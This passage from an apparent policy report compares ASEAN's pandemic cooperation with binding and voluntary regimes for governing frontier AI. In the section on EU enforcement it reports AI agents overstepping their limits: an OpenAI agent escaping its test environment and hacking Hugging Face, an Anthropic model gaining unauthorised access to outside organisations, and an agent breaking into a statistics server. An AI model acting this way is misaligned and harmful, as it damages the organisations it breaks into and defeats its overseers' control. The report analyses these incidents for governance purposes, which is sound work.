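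| March 2022 | 139,230 doses from the fund reach Cambodia | Cambodia has secured nearly 44 million doses in all |

Malaysia announced on the evening of 16 March that it would close its borders from 18 March. About 300,000 people commuted from Malaysia to Singapore, and their employers had roughly a day to find them somewhere to stay. Closing the border may well have been right, and no ASEAN rule covered it. A duty to give neighbours even three days' notice would have made the closure much less chaotic.

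### The fund and the reserve

The response fund was small and depended heavily on outsiders. The Philippines pledged $100,000, which its foreign secretary took from his department's travel budget (Manila Bulletin's *PH pledges $100,000 each to ASEAN COVID-19 response fund, COVAX facility*, 2021). Britain contributed $10.4 million (Thai PBS World's *Asean collects US$1.2 billion in aid from dialogue partners*), and Germany pledged about $6 million (Kinh tế & Đô thị's *Germany pledges EUR5 million for ASEAN Covid-19 Response Fund*). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced $1 million in September 2020 and paid it in June 2021.

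In February 2021, when the fund held about $15 million, members agreed to spend $10.5 million of it on vaccines and share the doses equally, according to Việt Nam News' *ASEAN to allocate $10.5m from response fund to buy COVID-19 vaccines*. ASEAN then had to negotiate an agreement with UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which would buy the doses. Six months later the secretary-general was still "hoping" to make the purchase (GMA News' *ASEAN to use response fund to buy COVID-19 vaccines*). The delivery to Cambodia, described in UNICEF's *ASEAN restocks supply of Pfizer doses protecting Cambodians from COVID-19* (2022), came thirteen months after the decision and made up about 0.3% of the country's supply.

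An equal share of the $10.5 million was $1.05 million per member, or about $7.50 for each of Cambodia's doses. At that price, the whole sum would have bought about 1.4 million doses for some 660 million people. Thai PBS World's *ASEAN to procure 10 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines under COVAX program* had reported a much larger order, which the money could not have paid for. Singapore alone set aside more than S$1 billion for vaccines, about seventy times the ASEAN sum.

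Sharing equally also made little medical sense. A delivery the size of Cambodia's would give Brunei one dose for every three residents and Indonesia one for every two thousand. But equal shares are easy to agree on because no government has to admit that another needs more.

The medical reserve, meant for masks, gloves and protective clothing, is more a list of pledges than a stockpile. Under the rules ASEAN approved, each member decides what to contribute and keeps it in its own warehouse. A government that needs supplies writes to the chair of a working group. Senior officials suggest a nearby source, the country that owns the supplies must approve their release, and the recipient is encouraged to arrange the transport. The rules set no deadline for any of these steps.

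Contributions were slow too. In October 2021, almost a year after the leaders launched the reserve, Singapore promised supplies worth S$7.9 million (The Star's *Singapore to donate S$8mil of medical supplies to Asean stockpile* (2021)). ASEAN's disaster relief centre in Jakarta, which already had goods in regional warehouses and didn't have to find a donor first, moved faster. Its deliveries in the second half of 2020 were modest, with 5,000 hygiene kits going to Philippine quarantine sites and a mobile storage unit to Malaysia.

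ASEAN is still extending its plans for pooled supplies. In October 2025 it proposed a wider medical supplies reserve with China, Japan and South Korea, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Proposes Medical Supplies Reserve To Boost Regional Health Preparedness* (2025). Maisarah (2026) reported that in September 2026 ASEAN's health ministers endorsed a five-year plan that includes pooling purchasing power for essential medicines.

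### Joint buying in the EU

The European Union pooled far more money and authority. In June 2020 its 27 governments agreed to let the European Commission, the EU's executive, buy vaccines for all of them. They promised not to negotiate separately with the same companies, and officials from seven countries joined the Commission's negotiating team. The Commission had about €2.7 billion for advance payments, or €6 per resident, while ASEAN's vaccine money came to less than two US cents per resident.

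Small countries benefited most. Malta and Luxembourg began vaccinating within days of Germany, and governments could claim doses in proportion to their population. According to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers had delivered about 952 million doses by the end of 2021, and about 80% of adults were fully vaccinated by then.

The EU was slow at the start, though. Britain and the United States made deals with Pfizer in July 2020, and the EU followed in November. AstraZeneca delivered only about a quarter of the doses the EU had expected in the first three months of 2021, and the Commission had little leverage over it. By the end of March, Britain had given about three times as many doses per person as the EU. Some of that gap came from haggling over price and legal liability, which looks unwise because a week of lockdown costs more than the vaccines.

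The EU is much richer than ASEAN, so it would have bought more vaccines under almost any arrangement. The EU's voting rules do not explain the difference, because all 27 governments had signed the purchasing agreement. They consented once, at the start, and a small team then negotiated each contract. A government could opt out of a contract without stopping the others from signing it. ASEAN's consensus rule would allow the same arrangement.

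### The health emergencies centre

ASEAN's health ministers first asked experts to consider a regional disease centre during the SARS outbreak. Seventeen years later, on 12 November 2020, the leaders announced an ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases. They had a feasibility study and a sponsor in Japan, which later pledged $50 million (VietnamPlus' *Japan pledges 50 million USD investment for ASEAN public health centre* (2023)), but they had not agreed on where to put the centre.

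Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam all wanted to host the centre. A consensus rule makes such a contest hard to end, because each candidate can block the others. Suppose hosting is worth 5 units to a country, and every member loses 1 unit for each year without a centre. If a candidate thinks it has an even chance of winning by waiting another year, it expects to gain 2.5 and lose 1, so it waits, and the ten members together lose 10. In a year without an epidemic, this loss is easy to overlook.

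In May 2022 the health ministers settled the contest by dividing the centre's functions among the candidates. *Thailand advocates for the conclusion of the Establishment Agreement* (2025), from Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that Thailand received the secretariat and emergency response, Indonesia detection, and Vietnam prevention. The founding agreement then had to satisfy three hosts as well as the other members.

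The deadline for signing that agreement has moved repeatedly:

- In May 2022, officials expected to sign in September, according to GeneOnline's *ASEAN Health Officials to Establish Regional CDC Following COVID-19*. In August they held a "soft launch" in Bangkok, as Vietnam Investment Review (2022) reported.
- In August 2024, Kao was still listing the centre among ASEAN's unfinished business (The Star's *Secretary-general outlines challenges faced by Asean* (2024)).
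- In July 2025, Thailand urged the other hosts to finish in time for the October summit.
- In January 2026, the three hosts met again to finalise the text, according to a calendar from ASEAN (2026).
- In May 2026, the agreement was still unsigned.

Splitting the centre across three countries also causes practical problems. In May 2026, officials from all three parts met in Phuket for an exercise. *First time in ASEAN! OICDDC Unites All ACPHEED Pillars* (2026), from Thailand's Department of Disease Control, reports that the split had left them with gaps in daily coordination, no shared data platform and "ambiguous activation triggers", meaning it was unclear when an outbreak should activate the centre. The officials agreed on a three-year plan that needs no signature, with quarterly meetings, a common platform and clear triggers.

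That was a sensible way around the deadlock, and the existing network of health officials can do some of the centre's work. But in September 2026 the health ministers still listed getting the centre running as a priority (Bernama, *ASEAN To Launch Strategic Health Agenda 2026-2030 At 17th AHMM*, 2026). Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, was already suggesting that the centre take on regional vaccine planning too (Ong, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, 2026).

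ASEAN's plan for the next epidemic depends on this centre. The coordination framework (ASEAN, 2024) creates no legal obligations, leaves real-time reporting voluntary and allows help only with the affected country's consent. But when a member reports a threat, the centre sends it a list of available supplies and experts without waiting for a request. This is useful because a government that is too proud or overwhelmed to ask for help only has to accept it.

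### The duty to tell WHO

ASEAN's members have binding duties in an epidemic under a global agreement, the International Health Regulations. The version in force during SARS covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China's silence about a new pneumonia did not breach it. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version now binds 196 parties.

A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours of learning about it. If the event might become an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Each country keeps a contact point that WHO can reach at any time. WHO can also follow up press and other unofficial reports, so a government that wants to hide an outbreak no longer controls the only source of information about it. When WHO follows up such a report, the government concerned has 24 hours to give a first reply.

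WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency. An expert committee advises on the decision, but member states do not vote on it. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox even though most of the committee opposed doing so.

Governments have met some of these duties better than others. They had until 2012 to build the laboratories and surveillance that the regulations require, but by late 2014 only 64 said they had done so. At the end of December 2019, WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for confirmation on 1 January and got it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Governments must also tell WHO about travel restrictions that go beyond its advice. By 7 February 2020, WHO knew of 72 countries with restrictions, but only 23 had reported them. The regulations set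 no penalty for any of these failures.

Even so, the duty to notify probably helped. It gave WHO the right to request information from China and a deadline to cite, and China answered within days. During SARS, China had taken months to become open about its outbreak.

Amendments to the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and create a committee that helps governments comply but cannot punish them. The United States rejected the amendments, so they do not bind it.

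The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty, is meant to make vaccine sharing fairer. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 with 124 votes in favour (Goh 2026, *The Pandemic Agreement and ASEAN*). The hardest part is an annex under which countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. Negotiators postponed it and set a deadline of May 2026. NYSEAN's *Putting the Pandemic Agreement Into Practice* explains that no country can ratify the treaty until governments have adopted the annex. The treaty then needs 60 ratifications, which could take years.

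Indonesia showed why the annex matters when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO around the start of 2007. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia feared it would not be able to afford the vaccine. Its complaint was reasonable, although withholding the samples endangered other countries. Governments may be just as reluctant to share evidence about AI incidents if foreign developers use it to improve their products without offering something in return, such as a free fix or early access to a safer model.

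### What carries over to AI

Contact points are the easiest part of the epidemic arrangements to copy for AI. In 2003 the ministers did not agree on a hotline until six weeks after WHO's alert, whereas in January 2020 officials could message people they already knew. For AI, the contact list would need to include developers and cloud companies as well as governments and their cyber response teams. ASEAN AI SAFE could maintain the list and occasionally test the numbers in the middle of the night.

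Plans need triggers that leave little room for dispute. For example, if two members report that the same AI model has interfered with a hospital or power grid, officials from all eleven members could join a call within an hour. The Phuket exercise showed that its triggers were inadequate before an epidemic put them to the test, which is a good reason to rehearse.

Shared staff would help most members more than shared equipment. WHO's outbreak network in the western Pacific, which includes Cambodia, fills gaps in specialist expertise, according to Kiripost's *WHO Health Emergency Network Targets Preparedness Gaps Across Asia-Pacific*. A similar team for AI could examine system records and advise a ministry on what to disconnect. Governments should agree beforehand on the team's access and its duty of secrecy, because it would be hard to negotiate foreign experts' access to confidential files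 during an attack.

An emergency response also needs someone with the authority to act before all the members can meet. ASEAN's members could agree in advance, by consensus, to let the secretary-general issue regional AI alerts on expert advice. These alerts would be non-binding, and each government would still need its own legal power to isolate an AI system.

Such authority will produce false alarms, and some are worth accepting. Suppose disconnecting a system for a day causes a loss of 1 unit, a real attack that continues causes a loss of 50, and disconnecting the system stops the attack. Disconnecting is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 2%, so most disconnections near that threshold would be unnecessary. The threshold would be higher in a hospital, where disconnecting a system can itself harm patients.

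Other parts of the comparison fail, most obviously speed. In January 2003, weeks before the SARS alert, a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Not every AI incident would spread that fast, but GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on the simulated company network took only hours. A special summit could at best discuss the aftermath. Pooled supplies would also arrive too late to keep a hospital running through the first day, so each hospital needs its own backups.

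ASEAN's rule that help requires consent works tolerably for epidemics because the country with the outbreak is also a victim and usually wants help. But a data centre in one member state could run an AI system that damages only other countries. That state's government would have little reason to ask for help and might not know that anything was wrong.

A health ministry can close its own hospitals and borders, but usually only a company in the United States or China can switch off an AI model running on its developer's servers. A Southeast Asian government can disconnect the systems under attack, but it has to persuade the company to shut down the model itself. It therefore needs a named contact there who has the authority to do so and has agreed in advance to take emergency calls. If the model's weights are open, there may be no one with that authority.

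## What binding regimes add and what they cost

The European Commission can order a foreign developer to withdraw a dangerous model from a market of about 450 million people, while a Southeast Asian government can only try to persuade the developer to switch it off. Governments took years to agree on the Commission's power, and the Commission has not yet used it. Other binding regimes, for AI and for older dangers, give their overseers much weaker powers.

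| Regime | Who has duties | Main duty | Who checks | After a breach | How the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Developers that offer them in the EU | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | Fines, restriction, recall | The Commission updates thresholds; the rest needs a new law |
| Californian and New York laws | Large developers | Follow a published safety plan, report incidents | State officials | Fines | New state law |
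| Council of Europe AI convention | States | Keep AI consistent with human rights | Each state, and a conference of members | Discussion | Every member must accept an amendment |
| Montreal Protocol | States | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | A committee, using states' data | Help, warnings, loss of trade rights | A vote can tighten limits for all |
| Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone | States in the region | Have no nuclear weapons and host none | UN nuclear inspectors | Fact-finding, referral to the UN | Members agree by consensus |

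### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number that triggers the new American export rule, would take a little over a year to do that many. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

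artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the developer of such a model four extra duties. It must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce risks to the EU, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The last duty arguably extends to Southeast Asia already. A company that sells a model in the EU and also runs it in Johor would have to secure the data centre there, but the Act gives the Malaysian government no right to find out whether it has done so.

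Words such as "adequate" and "undue" are imprecise, so a code of practice fills in the details. Developers can follow the code or show that they comply in some other way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter and that Meta declined. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

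Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model. The developer updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed. It also has independent experts test each new model, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. The code recommends giving testers at least twenty working days. ASEAN's guides set no comparable deadlines.

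The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, test models itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so for a company with a turnover of €50 billion the maximum is €1.5 billion. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

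The Act also makes it fairly easy to keep the threshold up to date. The Commission has to amend the figure of 10²⁵ when advances in technology make it a poor guide. The European Parliament or a large majority of EU governments can block the change, but no single government can. A similar change in ASEAN would need the consent of all eleven member governments.

### What the Commission has done so far

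As of 6 December 2026, the only known enforcement against frontier developers was written questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

The most important requests concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents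 there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would probably depend on whether the Act covers models that escape during tests, a question that *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market, but Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". Both readings are reasonable. If the narrower one is adopted, the EU's strongest AI rules will not cover the period when a developer first discovers what a new model can do and could first lose control of it.

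The Commission also depends on developers for most of what it knows. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). An open letter that Uuk describes argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

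That capacity is still small. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though the office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The problem extends beyond Europe. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were better at setting up institutions than at testing models or verifying compliance.

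Four months is too short to call the Act a failure, since complicated EU competition cases often take years. The Commission has already obtained answers that no ASEAN government had a right to demand, but it has not yet shown that it can make a frontier developer do something expensive.

### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. In effect, this makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company still writes them, and a vague plan is hard to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed plans.

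SB 53 also defines catastrophe, which ASEAN's guides do not. The definition covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are arbitrary, but officials in all eleven ASEAN countries could apply them.

The deadlines for reporting incidents differ considerably.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
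|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
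| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under a five-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. However, a developer that signs the EU code reports to authorities in the EU, not to the government of a victim outside it. SB 53 might not have required a report, because its critical incidents mostly involve death, injury or a model that deceives its developer. The agent in this case broke into a statistics server and injured no one.

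ASEAN's members can still make some use of these laws. A government that buys AI services from a developer could include a contract clause requiring copies of any incident reports that concern its country and that the developer files with authorities in the EU, California or New York. The developer would have written the reports anyway, so the clause would add very little work.

Fines under SB 53 go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent. From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, which will give outsiders a better idea of how much developers report.

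### A convention that leaves states to judge themselves

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses.

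The treaty's duties are strongest for public authorities. For private companies, each state decides whether to apply its rules directly or take other suitable measures. The treaty excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and states can exempt activities that protect national security. States report to a conference of the members, which can discuss their performance but cannot impose fines.

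This design resembles the haze treaty's and has similar weaknesses. The convention has no threshold for frontier models, no compulsory tests before release and no deadline for reporting an incident. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so any party can block one. No ASEAN member helped to negotiate the text, and any that wanted to join would need an invitation. The convention may well help people who are treated unfairly because of software that officials use, but it would do little about the theft of a model.

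### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a binding treaty that succeeded. It made states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have cut their use of the listed substances by about 99%. Every UN member has joined, including Timor-Leste in 2009.

The protocol makes it expensive to stay outside. Members may not buy the listed chemicals from non-members or sell to them, and the ban extends to some products that contain them. Staying out becomes more expensive as more countries join. Suppose that joining costs a country 3 units, and that a non-member loses half a unit of trade for each member. Staying out costs 2.5 units when there are five members, which is less than the cost of joining, but 3.5 units when there are seven, so the country is then better off joining.

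Poorer countries also had ten years longer to comply, and since 1991 a fund paid for by richer states has spent more than $4 billion helping them switch to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

The procedure for tightening limits is the most interesting part for ASEAN. The treaty's members must first try to agree by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can pass an "adjustment", as long as it has majorities among both developing and developed countries. After six months, the adjustment binds every member without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

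The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 the members decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a holdout has less bargaining power because the others can call a vote. ASEAN could use the same procedure without abandoning consensus, because members would agree to it once, when they signed the treaty.

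The protocol's members have also dealt with breaches. Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members accepted a new timetable, restricted Russian exports of the chemicals and made financial help depend on progress. Russia closed its last CFC factories in 2000. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can detect violations.

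Above all, the protocol was cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could also make the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, or about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted.

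Frontier AI has few producers too, but it has no such substitute. A hospital can often replace a dangerous AI agent with simpler software, but a government that forbids a powerful model gives up whatever that model could do for its economy and army. An agreement would be easier to reach if safe models became nearly as useful as unsafe ones and the leading developers expected to sell them.

### The region's own treaty

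Southeast Asia has already used binding rules against a catastrophic danger. On 15 December 1995, ASEAN's seven members at the time, together with Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, signed a treaty in Bangkok that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone when it took effect in 1997. The signatories promised not to develop, acquire or test nuclear weapons, and not to let anyone else station them on their territory.

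They also accepted inspections. Each member must have a full agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation and then for a fact-finding mission. The treaty's commission can refer a serious breach to the UN. The commission normally decides by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. So the region's governments have accepted majority voting and foreign inspectors before, when the subject was grave enough.

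ASEAN states could more easily agree to a binding ban on nuclear weapons because none of them had any. No army had to give anything up, and no company stood to lose a contract. Their position on AI is similar, because no company in the region trains frontier models. They could promise not to host a training run above 10²⁶ operations unless outside experts had checked the developer's safety tests and the data centre's security.

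This promise would cost more than the nuclear one, since Malaysia earns a lot from data centres and developers could build elsewhere. But it would affect only the largest training runs, so most data centres could carry on as before. It would also cost less now than after a country depends on a developer that trains there. Finding inspectors would be harder, because the atomic energy agency had decades of experience by 1995, while AI has no international inspectorate. Experts from Singapore's and Japan's AI safety institutes could perhaps carry out the first inspections.

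The treaty's fact-finding procedure also shows how reluctant members are to accuse one another. In 2010 an exile broadcaster published evidence that Myanmar's military government was interested in nuclear weapons, but no neighbour is known to have asked for a fact-finding mission. Myanmar signed a stricter agreement with the UN inspectors in 2013, when it had begun political reforms and wanted better relations with the West.

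The nuclear powers are the other weakness. A protocol to the treaty asks China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members or within the zone. For three decades none of them joined, although China has said it is willing. All five planned to sign in 2012, but the signing fell through when France, Russia and Britain wanted to attach reservations. One difficulty is that the zone includes the members' continental shelves and the sea up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. Some of the powers think this could restrict their submarines and warships, and China disputes some of the boundaries.

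The members could therefore decide what happens on their own territory, but they could not get the states with the weapons to promise restraint. The United States and China would probably be just as unwilling to let a Southeast Asian treaty limit what their developers do at home. An AI treaty among ASEAN's members could still keep the region from becoming the place where companies go to avoid inspection, but it would give much less protection against a model trained in California or Hangzhou.

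### Do states only promise what they would do anyway?

No member of the zone was about to build a bomb in 1995, so its nearly perfect compliance may be little evidence that the treaty had any effect. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the general argument that states keep most of their treaty commitments mainly because most treaties require little more than governments would do without them.

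Downs and his colleagues measured a treaty by its "depth", the distance between what it requires and what states would have done in its absence. A deeper treaty offers more to a state that cheats, so it needs stronger enforcement. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a government x more than it would spend anyway, that breaking the rule costs it r in reputation, and that it pays a penalty F with probability p. It obeys if

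x ≤ r + pF.

Without a penalty, pF is zero, and only rules that cost less than the embarrassment of breaking them will hold.

An invented example shows how misleading a high rate of compliance can be. Suppose the eleven ASEAN members inspect their data centres this many times a year:

0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6

Suppose a treaty requires two inspections a year, and only the seven countries that already carry out at least two join. All seven comply, but the treaty produces no extra inspections. If all eleven countries instead join a treaty that requires four, three already comply, the four closest to complying increase their inspections to four, and the other four do nothing. Compliance is lower, at 64%, but the region gains six inspections a year.

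The best-known reply is *On Compliance* (1993), in which the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom break treaties out of calculated self-interest. More often the rule is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or skill to carry it out, or change takes longer than expected. If so, clear wording and practical help do more than penalties. The Montreal fund fits this account, since many poor countries met their targets once they received money for new equipment. Russia's case supports both sides, because Russia received help and faced restrictions at the same time.

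Researchers have also tried to test whether a legal commitment changes behaviour. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons studied governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade, and found that they kept to it more often than other governments in similar circumstances. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept the rule when they were already able and willing to keep it. Most of the effect disappeared when she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched countries and again found an effect. The dispute depends on how well statistics can capture a government's intentions, which nobody observes directly.

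A broader review gives more support to Downs. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 studies of treaties on subjects from human rights to the environment. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to make treaties more effective. The studies varied in quality, and treaties on difficult subjects may look worse simply because the subjects are difficult.

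The design of a binding rule can also affect whether it is obeyed. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design and Compliance* (1994) compared two kinds of rules meant to stop tankers from dumping oily water at sea. Captains often ignored limits on how much they could discharge, because hardly anyone could catch them in the open ocean. Nearly all shipowners obeyed a rule requiring new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and a ship without them could lose its insurance or its right to trade. For AI, a rule requiring large data centres to keep tamper-proof records of their biggest training runs would be easier to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly.

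Legal force probably changes behaviour somewhat, especially where courts, journalists or opposition parties can hold a government to its commitments. In her later work on human rights treaties, Simmons found the clearest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Several ASEAN members fit that description. But the effect is too modest to rely on when compliance is burdensome and no one monitors it.

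### The price of binding rules

A binding law usually takes longer to make than non-binding guidance. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024 and the duties for these models applied a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine a frontier developer until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make it law.

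A treaty can also lose members that a voluntary text would have kept, as when the United States rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations. These absences matter most for weakest-link tasks like guarding model weights, where one country that hosts weights but stays outside the treaty could undo the others' work.

Companies may also leave, but how easily they can do so depends on what triggers the duty. A rule on hosting applies only where the data centre stands, so a developer can avoid it by building elsewhere. The EU attaches its duties to sales, so a developer can escape them only by giving up its European customers. In July 2024 Meta held back some new models from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its complaint was largely about data protection law. ASEAN has more people than the EU but an economy only about a fifth of the size.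 A common rule on sales would give its members far more leverage than separate national rules, but still much less than the EU has.

Legislators can also postpone a binding duty shortly before it takes effect. The AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, and moved the date for most of them to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, have until August 2028.

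Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to great difficulty with technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the requirements unless someone later modifies it substantially, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A grid operator could therefore buy an AI system in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet them.

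The postponement differed from ASEAN's decision to move its haze-free target from 2020 to 2030 because the EU had to change a law in public, and it did not change the duties of frontier developers. The same amendment gave the AI Office more authority, including sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and clearer powers to conduct on-site inspections.

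EU members have also had trouble putting the AI Act into practice. Each was supposed to name a single contact point for supervising the Act by August 2025, but Yicai reported that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. Vietnam will face the same demands as it implements its own AI law. If ASEAN made a similar law for all its members, Laos and Timor-Leste, which have far fewer officials than most EU countries, would need help to hire and train supervisors before the first deadline.

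## Voluntary rules with consequences for those who ignore them

With a voluntary rule, Laos and Timor-Leste would not have to rush to staff a regulator before a legal deadline, but companies and governments would need a reason other than legal obligation to follow it. AI developers have made public promises since 2023, and researchers who checked them found large gaps between the promises and what the companies did. Finance is a better example, because many governments have rewritten their laws to satisfy anti-money-laundering recommendations that do not legally bind them.

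### What AI companies do with their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as safety testing and security. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score what the 16 companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

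A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that counted, but it may still have security measures. Companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret, but outsiders then can't tell whether a company is guarding its weights well or barely at all. The study also can't show how much the companies would have done without the promises.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out the level at which they would treat a risk as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on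 every criterion would have scored 52%.

These criteria are stricter than the Seoul promises, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word. However, the companies generally had not set numerical limits on risk or said which capabilities would make them pause development, and both measures are close to what they had promised in Seoul.

Competition weakens such promises further. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has this option, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them, much as the most reluctant government does under a consensus rule.

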